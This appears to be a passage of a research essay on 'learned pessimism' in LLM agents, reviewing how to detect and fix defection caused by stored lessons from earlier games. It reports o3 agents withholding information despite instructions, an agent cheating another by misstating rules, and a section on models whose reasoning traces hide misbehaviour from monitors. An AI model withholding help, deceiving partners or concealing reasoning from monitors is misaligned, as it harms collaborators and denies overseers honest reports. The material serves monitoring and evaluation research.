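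The scheme also has no label for good reasoning. All three labels describe failures, and each trace apparently received exactly one, since the percentages in each column add up to about 100%. Even the groups with neutral lessons, which earned more than any others, therefore had every trace labeled a failure. If an agent was cautious for sound reasons, its trace would still have received one of the three labels, and learned pessimism might have seemed the closest.

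The printed examples suggest that the coders applied the labels loosely. Madmoun and Lahlou's example of generic reasoning is a Mixtral agent that contributed half its tokens in round 1 to encourage the others. They object that it didn't adapt to its opponents, but it had nothing to adapt to yet. They call the Qwen agent's decision not to spend 10 tokens on punishment a clear case of heuristic over-fitting, but in the printed excerpt the agent cites no lesson and weighs the costs of punishing now against the benefits of waiting.

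The comparison with neutral lessons has a more basic problem. Those lessons were sentences such as "Consider your options carefully", so the agents that read them had no pessimistic lesson to cite. If citing a pessimistic lesson counted towards the label, the label's definition explains part of the gap between 62% and under 5%. A coder would also have been able to tell from the citations which condition a trace came from, and might then have found more pessimism in the full curriculum if they expected it there.

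The comparison would be fairer if researchers removed every reference to a lesson from the traces before coding them. Two coders who didn't know which condition each trace came from would then look only for missing calculations and early predictions of defection. Agents that had read neutral lessons, or none, could show both signs, so the coding method would no longer guarantee part of the difference between conditions.

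The 62% figure is still useful evidence that agents read the lessons and repeated the lessons' outlook, since they could have ignored it. It doesn't show that the lessons caused 62% of defections, because some of those agents might have defected anyway and cited the lesson to justify it.

### Counting words

Counting words by program avoids disagreements between coders and makes it possible to analyse far more text. Liu and colleagues did this with more than 378,000 reasoning traces from their memory experiments. They used one list of forward-looking terms, including "future", "reputation", "encourage" and "forgive", and another of history-following or defensive terms, including "risk", "betray", "retaliate" and "pattern". For each combination of model and game, they calculated

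forward-looking ratio = forward-looking terms / (forward-looking terms + history-following terms).

With 80 past rounds visible, the average ratio was 0.504 in the ten combinations where cooperation held up, meaning that agents used the two kinds of terms about equally often. The average was 0.340 in the 18 combinations where cooperation declined, meaning that agents used about twice as many history-following terms as forward-looking ones.

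Some of the difference may come from the games and records the agents were describing, rather than from how they reasoned. Five of the ten cooperative combinations were prisoner's dilemmas, compared with two of the other 18, so some of the gap may reflect the vocabulary each game calls for. An agent that has seen 80 rounds of cooperation also has more reason to write about maintaining cooperation than one that has seen 80 rounds of defection, even if both reason in the same way.

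Individual words can also be misleading. In one cooperative trace, a Llama-4-Scout agent noted that both players had "consistently chosen" the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma, and that a lower claim might lead the other player to retaliate. "Consistently" and "retaliate" are both on the history-following list, but the agent was explaining why it should keep cooperating.

The lists give even stranger results on traces from Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment. In the last round of a three-round game, a Mixtral agent defected because there were "no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". Its printed trace contains two forward-looking terms, "future" and "reciprocity", and no history-following ones, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The DeepSeek agent's trace, the clearest printed example of learned pessimism, contains no term from either list, so it gets no score.

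Liu and colleagues also compared defensive words, such as "defection" and "suspicious", with cooperative ones, such as "trust" and "mutual". The table shows how often each type appeared per 1,000 words when agents could see 2 or 80 past rounds.

| Model | Defensive words, 2 rounds | Defensive words, 80 rounds | Cooperative words, 2 rounds | Cooperative words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |
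| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |

Agents wrote less about cooperation, while defensive language hardly changed and became slightly less common in four of the five models. A detector that searched only for suspicious language would have missed the drop in cooperative language. The second pair of lists also has ambiguities. In the DeepSeek agent's phrase "mutual defection", for example, "mutual" counts as cooperative and "defection" as defensive.

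Searching for mentions of defection also produces many false alarms. With 80 visible rounds, some models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their traces and still cooperated at high rates. An agent has to mention defection to explain why it forgives a defection or avoids starting a cycle of retaliation.

Searching traces for mentions of defection would reveal little if agents without learned pessimism often mention it too. Suppose 20 of 100 agents have learned pessimism and all of them mention defection, as do 90% of the other 80. The search flags 92 agents, of which only 20 (about 22%) have learned pessimism. Choosing agents at random would do almost as well, since 20% of all the agents have it.

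### When defecting language and behaviour don't match

More specific phrases produce fewer false alarms, but they can miss agents that cooperate poorly without saying so. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this without the usual temptation to defect. Ten copies of a model needed information from one another to complete their tasks. Sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions told all the agents to maximise the group's revenue. The agents hadn't read lessons from any earlier game.

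The agents wrote private thoughts before acting in each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases such as "withhold", "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first", which they called hard defection. They counted conditional phrases such as "wait for" separately, because an agent that uses them may just be waiting for a reply.

| Model | Thoughts with any defecting phrase | Thoughts with hard defection | Tasks per run |
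|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.9% | 39.3% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.8% | 8.1% | 113.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.9% | 0.3% | 11.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.4% | 0.0% | 164.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 115.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 156.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.4% | 0.1% | 43.8 |
| o3-mini | 1.7% | 0.1% | 27.2 |

In its reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to trade, which fits its low task completion. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". But GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini completed even fewer tasks, and their reasoning contained almost no hard defection. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between hard defection and tasks completed is only about −0.3.

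Poor results can come from incompetence as well as unwillingness to help, so Yadav and colleagues ran a test to separate the two. In one version, the program automatically requested all the information an agent needed, and the agents decided whether to send it. In another, the program automatically answered every request. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both, which suggests that it had trouble with the tasks themselves.

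The other two low scorers, o3 and o3-mini, reached 95% and 92% of the maximum when the program answered requests, but only 15% and 17% when the agents had to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that both models withheld information. The two cooperated about equally badly by that measure, but hard defection appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and only 0.1% of o3-mini's.

Withholding may not explain all of o3-mini's shortfall. When requests were automatic, it answered 76.5% of them, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, compared with 95% in the ordinary game. The many requests may have distracted it from finishing its own work. Even so, changing who sent the information revealed a problem that the search for phrases had missed.

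### A test that changes the lesson and the horizon

The best way to find out whether a lesson caused an agent to defect is to change the lesson and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The four-way comparison described earlier does this by running short and long games, each with the lesson and with a neutral text. To also measure how much a mistake lowers payoffs, every version should use the same fixed co-players, so that their reactions to the lesson can't affect the result.

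Two versions of a two-player prisoner's dilemma can differ only in the chance that each round leads to another, which is 25% in the short version and 90% in the long one. Both use Madmoun and Lahlou's payoffs, and the opponent in both is a program that always plays grim trigger. As calculated earlier, always defecting earns an average of 5.3 points in the short game, compared with 4 for steady cooperation. In the long game, always defecting earns 14, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

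Suppose researchers run 100 games of each type and find the following rates of cooperation in round 1. These numbers are invented.

| Chance of another round | Neutral text | Pessimistic lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| 90% | 80% | 25% | −55 points |

The fall of 20 percentage points in the short game is justified caution. Each agent that switches from steady cooperation to defection gains about 1.3 points, so the lesson raises the average payoff by about 0.27 points. The lesson does harm in the long game, where the same switch loses an agent 16 points and the fall of 55 percentage points lowers the average payoff by 8.8 points.

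The lesson reduces cooperation by 35 percentage points more in the long game than in the short one. With 100 games of each type, the margin of error is about 11 points for the change in the short game, 12 for the change in the long game and 16 for the difference between the two changes. All three results would therefore be too large for chance to explain.

The change in the long game is the main measure of harm, and the short game helps explain it. The difference between the two changes is not enough by itself. If an agent cooperated 80% of the time in both games after a neutral text and 25% after the lesson, the difference would be zero because the agent never distinguished between the two horizons, but it would still lose 8.8 points in the long game.

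This test also limits how many traces coders should attribute to the lesson. In the invented long game, 75 of 100 agents defect after reading the lesson, but about 20 would have defected anyway. If the lesson never makes a would-be defector cooperate, it causes about 55 of the 75 defections, or 73%. Coders who attributed 70 of the 75 defections to learned pessimism would be wrong about roughly 15 of them, even if all 70 agents had cited the lesson.

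Grim trigger keeps the arithmetic simple, but a fair test should also use programs that copy the play of agents that have read no lesson. If those agents usually defect, expecting defection may be right in the long game too. Tests against fixed programs measure only what one agent loses by misjudging the others, so they can't show the collective mistake in which a shared lesson makes everyone defect.

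### Testing a single trace

The crossed test measures how often a lesson changes behaviour in a group of agents. Researchers can use smaller changes to study a single decision, such as the DeepSeek agent's choice in the opening case.

The simplest way to detect learned pessimism is to remove the lessons and see whether the agent's decisions change. Researchers would restore the agent's round 1 prompt, replace the lessons with neutral text of the same length, and sample many decisions from both this version and the original, because one changed answer could be chance. In 250 simulated games reported in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025), a Mixtral agent facing opponents that never defected sometimes defected more than 60% of the time and sometimes hardly at all, even with the same instructions and a low temperature of 0.1.

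Removing the three lessons one at a time would also test whether the agent correctly reported which one mattered. It named the lesson from the four-player game as particularly important. If removing that lesson changes nothing, the other two may have been enough to produce the same choice, so researchers should also try each lesson alone.

They could next change single statements about the horizon or the punishment rule, in either the game's rules or the lesson.

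| Change to the prompt | Agent that ignores the lesson's conditions | Agent that applies them |
|---|---|---|
| The rules give three rounds instead of ten | Defects at the same rate | Defects more |
| The lesson refers to ten-round games instead of three-round games | Defects at the same rate | Defects more |
| The rules no longer include punishment | Defects at the same rate | Defects more |

If the agent's traces reach the same conclusion in the same words whether the game has three rounds or ten, the agent probably didn't use the number of rounds. Researchers should repeat the same rule changes with neutral lessons, since some models ignore the number of rounds whatever they have read.

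A third method tests whether a particular sentence in the trace affected the model's decision. Researchers cut the trace just before that sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it cooperates. They then repeat this with the sentence included. In the DeepSeek trace, the obvious sentence to test is the prediction that mutual defection will dominate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model cooperates in 50 of 100 continuations without that prediction and in 10 of 100 with it. The prediction then lowers cooperation by 40 percentage points, which suggests that the agent defected largely because of what it expected the others to do. If the model instead cooperates in only 12 of 100 continuations without the prediction, the agent was likely to defect anyway, and the decision was mostly made earlier, perhaps when the agent recalled the lessons.

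Researchers can also replace the prediction with its opposite, such as a statement that the others will probably contribute at first. If the agent then cooperates, its expectations affect its choice. If it still defects and gives another reason, the original explanation was probably a rationalisation. These results need some caution, because the model may be reacting partly to how poorly the inserted sentence fits the surrounding text. The method also requires a model that can continue from a partly written trace, which is possible with the open models in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment but not with every commercial model.

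When researchers use repeated sampling to find the cases where a lesson had an effect, and pick the prompts with the largest changes, some of those changes will be due to chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for tests of this type, including a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise. The filter uses cross-fitting, which generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and measuring the effect with another.

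Their release also includes g-mean², a score for monitors. The g-mean is usually the geometric mean of two rates, so its square is their product. For learned pessimism, the rates would be the share of affected traces that a monitor flags and the share of unaffected traces that it leaves unflagged. In the earlier example, a search for mentions of defection flags all the affected traces but leaves only 10% of the others unflagged, so it scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 out of a possible 1.

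### How far traces can be trusted in late 2026

Reading traces is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only its actions. A model is monitorable to the extent that someone reading its reasoning can accurately predict a particular property of its behaviour. The paper found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

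*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between influence, or why a model gave an answer, and process, or which steps it took. Detecting learned pessimism involves both, since we need to know whether a lesson led the agent to defect and whether the agent recalculated its incentives. A trace can be reliable about one and not the other. For example, an agent may write out a correct calculation without mentioning that a lesson had already determined what it would do.

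In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), models made recommendations after receiving stored information about a user, and a monitor had to identify from the reasoning whether that information had affected the answer. A similar test for learned pessimism could place a lesson from an earlier game in the prompt. The monitor would pass only if it could distinguish agents whose decisions were changed by the lesson from those that read it but decided independently of it.

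Evidence from 2026 suggests that learned pessimism will become harder to detect in the reasoning traces of newer models. In March, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning, and saw this as good news because such models might also struggle to hide things from a monitor. In those tests, further training after the initial stage quickly reduced this control.

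By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It examined two abilities that could make traces less informative: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling the written reasoning on request. The first improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training. Reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and training on text from other models can increase the second.

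OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of monitorability, and some evidence supports that caution. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the type of control and the monitoring test. A model that can follow an instruction about the style of its reasoning won't necessarily conceal the influence of a lesson.

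*Astra is hard to monitor* also offers more direct evidence of a decline. It quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks. According to the card, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. An agent with learned pessimism has no obvious reason to hide it, so it may be more candid in its trace than a misbehaving agent. But if the agent can decide without writing much down, it may leave out the lesson because it doesn't need to mention it.

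Training can also make traces misleading by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including pressure from monitors and mistakes that allow the written reasoning to affect a model's grade. If such a mistake led to a penalty for mentioning a shortcut, the model might learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

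The same could happen if developers penalised agents for writing that others will defect. The pessimistic sentences might disappear while the agents continued to defect, and developers relying on a count like Madmoun and Lahlou's could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Developers who use traces to detect learned pessimism should therefore avoid rewarding or penalising what agents write in them.

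These findings apply only indirectly to the agents in the original experiment. Those agents used models from 2024 that wrote their reasoning in a required field before choosing an action. A newer reasoning model may work through the decision before it starts its answer. It could then use the same field for a short justification of a choice it has already made, so researchers would need the earlier reasoning to look for the three signs.

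### Checking the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it decides. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these numbers into many features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the model's choice changes.

Chojnacki used this method on small open models in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. For the model Gemma-2B, each test showed one of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the probability that the model would defect in the fourth. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal activity at one layer:

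new activity = old activity + strength × feature direction.

One feature responded to the idea of sacrifice. Averaged over all 64 histories, the probability of defection was about 55% without steering, 22% when Chojnacki strengthened this feature, and 69% when steering in the opposite direction. The prompt and the history stayed the same, so the change must have come from the steering.

To apply this to learned pessimism, researchers would look for features that become more active after an agent reads a pessimistic lesson but not after it reads a neutral one. They would then suppress those features and see whether the agent cooperated again in a long game. Renewed cooperation would be evidence that the lesson worked through those features, whatever the agent wrote in its trace.

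Steering alone can't establish this, because a feature may change the choice without being the one that the lesson affects. Chojnacki's prompt named the two actions "green" and "blue", and features for those colours also had large effects on defection. The effect of the sacrifice feature also didn't always grow steadily with steering strength. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of which had read a lesson from another game.

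## What prevents or reverses it?

Leaving the lessons out is the only remedy with direct evidence. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, groups of agents earned more with neutral lessons, or with none, than after the full curriculum. But agents that carry nothing from one task to the next also lose helpful lessons. Developers can instead choose different games for agents to learn from, test each lesson before storing it, retrain the model that receives it, or change the rules of the later game. Researchers have tried versions of the last three, but not on agents given pessimistic lessons.

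### Starting with different games

The original experiment partly tested the effect of changing the sequence of games. The direct-precursor groups skipped both prisoner's dilemmas and earned 45.4 tokens more than the full-curriculum groups. Given the standard deviations Madmoun and Lahlou report (52.8 and 40.1 tokens), this gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scrambled groups also earned more than the full-curriculum groups, by 28.4 tokens or about 2.7 standard errors. Fewer defection games, or the same games in another order, seem to do less harm. But the groups also read different numbers of lessons, and defection was the equilibrium in every preparatory game.

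Madmoun and Lahlou tested neither a sequence that began with cooperation nor lessons written by people. The later studies by El Mir and colleagues and by Teo don't fill these gaps.

Starting with a stag hunt might not be enough. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, mixed groups of the same four models cooperated 0% of the time when they couldn't send messages. Claude would have received that figure in its summary and could easily have concluded that hunting stag isn't worthwhile. A cooperative lesson has to come from games in which the agents actually cooperate, such as a stag hunt with messages. Similarly, people cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma if they had coordinated successfully earlier.

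A lesson from successful cooperation can also be too broad. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the two-player prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects. If it has learned to always cooperate, it earns nothing. If it has learned to cooperate first and then copy its partner's previous move, it earns 9 points, only 1 less than if it had defected throughout. Against a partner that follows the same conditional rule, it earns 30 points, while an agent that always defects earns 14. The conditional lesson is the better one to test first because it risks little and can gain a lot.

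### Testing lessons before storing them

Tang and colleagues treat a new lesson as a hypothesis, which a model first writes in four parts. The table shows these parts for one of their examples and for a version of the lesson to defect.

| Part | Lesson about booking flights | Lesson to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The user wants a round trip and gives both dates | The game has three rounds, the players know this, and nobody can punish |
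| Behaviour | Choose the round-trip option and enter both dates before searching | Defect from round 1 |
| Expected effect | The search includes both dates | The agent earns more than it would without the lesson |
| Check | The booking database | The agent's total score |

The program then temporarily adds the lesson to the agent's memory and compares the agent's scores with and without it. By default, it uses 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples and 16 tasks the agent could already do. Many of the counterexamples look like the original task but call for different behaviour.

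Scores run from 0 to 1. The program keeps a lesson if the lesson raises the average score on the first set by at least 0.03, fails on at most 5% of the counterexamples, and lowers the average score on the solved tasks by no more than 0.01. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson that fails on even one counterexample doesn't pass.

If a lesson helps but fails on some counterexamples, the program may narrow its precondition once and repeat the tests. One lesson told an agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It raised scores by 10.4 percentage points on the cases it was meant to help with, but failed on 3 of the 16 counterexamples. The narrower version applied only when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. It raised scores by 7.6 points and failed on none of the counterexamples.

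The program rejects lessons it can't repair in this way. One rejected lesson was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output. It improved scores on several tasks but failed on 5 of the 16 counterexamples, which included instructions planted by an attacker.

The method worked well on the tasks Tang and colleagues chose, which included web browsing, customer service and coding. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, an agent using the method completed 78.8% of tasks, compared with 68.2% for the best competing method with the same model. The next table shows what happened when Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method. A stored lesson counts as harmful if it lowers scores on separate tasks.

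| Version | AppWorld tasks completed | Stored lessons that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Lessons in free text instead of four parts | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| No counterexamples | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No previously solved tasks | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| A language model's judgement instead of an objective check | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| No narrowing of preconditions | 75.4% | 4.4% |

Claude wrote its lessons as free text, and Madmoun and Lahlou's program stored them without testing. Asking Claude to review its own lessons would take less compute than playing more games, but the fifth row suggests it would be less reliable.

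### What screening would do with "defect from round 1"

Tang and colleagues didn't test their method on social dilemmas, but the payoffs show roughly what would happen. In the first trial's two-player game, both agents cooperated twice and then defected, so each earned 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points. An agent that defected from round 1 would also have earned 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 if its partner had defected in response. The lesson gains nothing even in the kind of game that produced it, so the program would reject it.

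The lesson could pass this first step if partners were slow to retaliate or defected anyway. The program would then need counterexamples to show where the lesson fails. In a ten-round game against a grim-trigger partner, an agent that follows the lesson earns 14 points, while one that cooperates until the last round earns 32. If the precondition were only "short games" and the program applied the lesson here, the lesson would fail, and the program would try to narrow it to three-round games without punishment.

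Tang and colleagues' program retrieves a lesson only when its precondition matches the current task, whereas Madmoun and Lahlou's program showed every agent every lesson. With Tang and colleagues' method, the narrower lesson would probably do no harm in the target game because the agent would never see it. That holds whether the DeepSeek agent had ignored the lesson's conditions or used the lesson to predict its co-players. A fixed rule could easily distinguish three rounds from ten, but a language model judging the match might make the same mistake as the agent and treat the lesson as relevant to the target game.

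Games would also cause problems that the original tasks mostly avoid. The tests can reject a false lesson only if they include a case where it fails, and none of the games before the target game had a punishment stage. The program can generate new cases as well as reuse old ones, but it would have to introduce punishment on its own. Even with suitable cases, 16 successes are weak evidence. A lesson that would fail in 17% of similar cases still has about a 5% chance of passing all 16. Detecting a 5% failure rate with the same confidence would take 59 cases.

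Payoffs also vary by chance, and by default the method counts any drop in score as a failure. If a lesson had no effect, the score would still fall slightly in about half the comparisons, so the lesson would pass all 16 counterexamples only about once in 65,000 attempts. Repeating each game and averaging the results wouldn't solve this, because about half of the averages would still fall slightly. The tester would have to allow a small drop or use the same random choices in both versions of each game.

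A lesson meant for a whole group needs to be tested on a whole group as well as on a single reader, because its effect depends on who else reads it. If only one agent reads the lesson and its partners usually defect, the lesson saves that agent a point in round 1 and may pass the test. But if a program gives the same lesson to agents that would otherwise have cooperated twice, each earns 3 points instead of 7.

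Screening one lesson on ten-round games with punishment would take 6,400 model calls, because each of the 40 default cases is played with and without the lesson and each game needs 80 decisions. That is about two-thirds of the calls needed for the target games in all four of Madmoun and Lahlou's main conditions. Shorter games would need fewer calls, but the problem is also hardest to detect in them.

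### Training agents to look ahead

Developers could instead train the agent to consider the future, so that a discouraging prompt has less influence. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B by training a small set of extra weights on reasoning traces from the public goods game. They chose traces that discussed long-term consequences, regardless of the action that followed. The tuned model then played all four of their games against copies of itself.

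| Game | Original, 2 visible rounds | Tuned, 2 visible rounds | Original, 80 visible rounds | Tuned, 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (used in training) | 74.9% | 99.9% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2% | 71.0% | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 37.8% | 92.1% | 34.8% | 100.0% |

Cooperation rose in the three games that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than which option to name in the public goods game. It may still have learned simply to cooperate, because 98% of the traces Liu and colleagues selected ended in cooperation, even though they ignored the actions when selecting them.

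The results don't show whether the tuned model has better judgement or simply always cooperates. Every game had a 99% chance of another round, and every partner was another copy of the tuned model. Under these conditions, an agent that always cooperates would look the same as one that would stop if its partner defected. The main results include no defecting partners and no short games in which defection would be the better choice.

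The tuned model didn't always cooperate. With 5, 20 or 40 visible rounds, one or two of the eight traveler's dilemma runs collapsed into low claims. Liu and colleagues present the fine-tuning as a test of their explanation, not as a practical solution. The training also addressed the effect of a game's own record, so testing whether it helps against learned pessimism would require putting a pessimistic lesson in the tuned model's prompt.

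### Cooperation that others can't exploit

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong when training aims only at cooperation. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then divide some coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and these roles vary between rounds. Over many rounds, both do best if the player who values the coins more always takes them.

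They trained agents in three ways. Some learned to maximise their own reward, and became greedy. Others learned to maximise the two players' joint reward. The third group learned through a method called Advantage Alignment, which gives each move the weight

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × S.

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected the move turned out for the agent and its partner, respectively. S is a sum of the agent's earlier A₁ values, with recent ones counting more, and β and γ are positive constants. Training favours moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well (S is positive) and moves that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly (S is negative). The agent should therefore learn to treat its partner as its partner has treated it.

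The table shows average payoffs per round.

| How the agent trained | Payoff against its own kind | Payoff against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The joint-reward agents did best among themselves but lost heavily to greedy ones. A greedy agent also earned slightly more from them than they earned from each other, so greed was the better strategy against them. Against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a greedy agent earned 30.0 points, compared with the 41.6 those agents earned together, so a self-interested partner does better by cooperating with them.

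Piche and colleagues trained new agents against fixed opponents. An agent that faced GPT-OSS-120B, with its reasoning set to low, learned to cheat it. The new agent sometimes misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which decided who valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS accepted the resulting unfair split. Agents that trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with Olmo 3 failed when Piche and colleagues reused the settings from Qwen. The successful agents also earned more than partners that always cooperated (44.9 against 37.1), so they weren't always fair. Telling an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in a prisoner's dilemma, but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two more complicated games.

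These experiments had two players and did not include lessons from other games. A useful next test would be to add "defect from round 1" to the prompt of an agent that had learned reciprocity. If the agent obeyed, its training would offer little protection against such lessons, even if it handled greedy partners well.

### Letting agents talk

An agent that has learned a pessimistic lesson might still cooperate if the other players could tell it that they intended to. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each player could broadcast one word before choosing. Their published abstract gives a cooperation rate of 48.3% for mixed groups with messages, while a revised version gives 96.7%.

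The payoffs support the higher figure. Groups of two same-family pairs that could send messages averaged exactly 30.0 points with no variation. This is the maximum for three rounds, so every player must have hunted stag every time. The appendix gives their rate as 100%, but the published table gives 50.0%. The rate was evidently halved in the table, and the same error would explain the lower figure for mixed groups.

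Most successful groups settled on an obvious signal. "Stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds, and less direct words such as "together" worked less well. Players had little reason to lie, because a player who expects the other three to hunt stag does best by joining them.

In the public goods game, a player can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping its tokens. Messages raised contributions but lowered the average payoff, so the cost of punishment must have risen, from about 73 to 158 tokens per player. Broken promises may have provoked some of the punishment, but the averages can't show this. The agents would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

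Messages worked much better when each contributed token returned a full token to its giver. With messages, the average payoff of OpenAI's models more than doubled, although it's unclear how many rounds they played. These agents lost nothing by contributing, so they mainly had to coordinate, as in a stag hunt.

*Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) found that communication before play made models' strategies more stable, but it measured variation, not payoff. More stable strategies aren't necessarily more cooperative, since agents that defected every time would be perfectly stable. Trusting messages also makes agents vulnerable to liars, like the player in El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt who promised to hunt stag but hunted hare.

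None of the groups that could send messages had read lessons. A credible message could correct learned pessimism if it is mainly a wrong forecast about other players, but may change nothing if the agent is copying the lesson's advice.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Another option is to change the rules so that cooperation no longer depends on trust. CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares several such changes using the same models and games. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average results for four social dilemmas on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

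| Rule | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator choose for them, depending on who else does so | 0.695 |
| Repetition | Agents play the same partners again | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | Agents meet new partners and see those partners' recent games | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | The record also covers the partners' earlier partners, and so on | 0.227 |
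| None | Agents play once | 0.072 |

In theory, all four kinds of rule can support cooperation in these games, but some were much easier for the models to use than others. More information about reputations seems to have made cooperation harder. Under the reputation rules, agents also wrote far more often that they were unsure what others would do. A pessimistic agent would have the same histories to interpret, so reputation looks like the least promising remedy here.

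Contracts can make cooperation the better choice whatever an agent expects the other player to do, an advantage that the average scores don't show. Suppose a player who defects on a cooperator in the two-player prisoner's dilemma must pay that cooperator 3 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3. Cooperating earns more in both cases, so a wrong forecast doesn't change the agent's best choice. Any payment above 2 points has the same effect.

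A mediator can protect a pessimistic agent in a similar way. Suppose the mediator plays for anyone who uses it, cooperating if both players use it and defecting otherwise. If the partner uses the mediator, a player earns 3 points by using it too and 1 point by defecting independently. If the partner acts alone, using the mediator earns the same as defecting, so an agent that expects the worst loses nothing by using it.

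These rules also changed which behaviour succeeded in the long run. Tewolde ran a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common. Without any added rule, the simulation eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose above 0.99.

The ranking depends on how CoopEval implemented each rule, and Tewolde says other versions could rank differently. Researchers are still studying how well the rules protect weaker agents from exploitation and whether agents might use them to collude against outsiders. In a test of another mechanism, Tewolde's team told agents how similar they were to their partners. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, and making the score arbitrary made little difference, so anyone who controlled the score could persuade agents to trust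 a defector.

Contracts and mediators also need someone to enforce the payments or carry out the chosen actions, and agents with different owners may have no one to do this. CoopEval's agents also read no lessons from earlier games. Many defected in single games anyway, so the results show that better rules can overcome a tendency to defect, but not that they can overcome advice to defect. A pessimistic agent might vote against a contract or refuse to use a mediator because it is following a lesson to defect. A test would need to record those decisions as well as the final moves.
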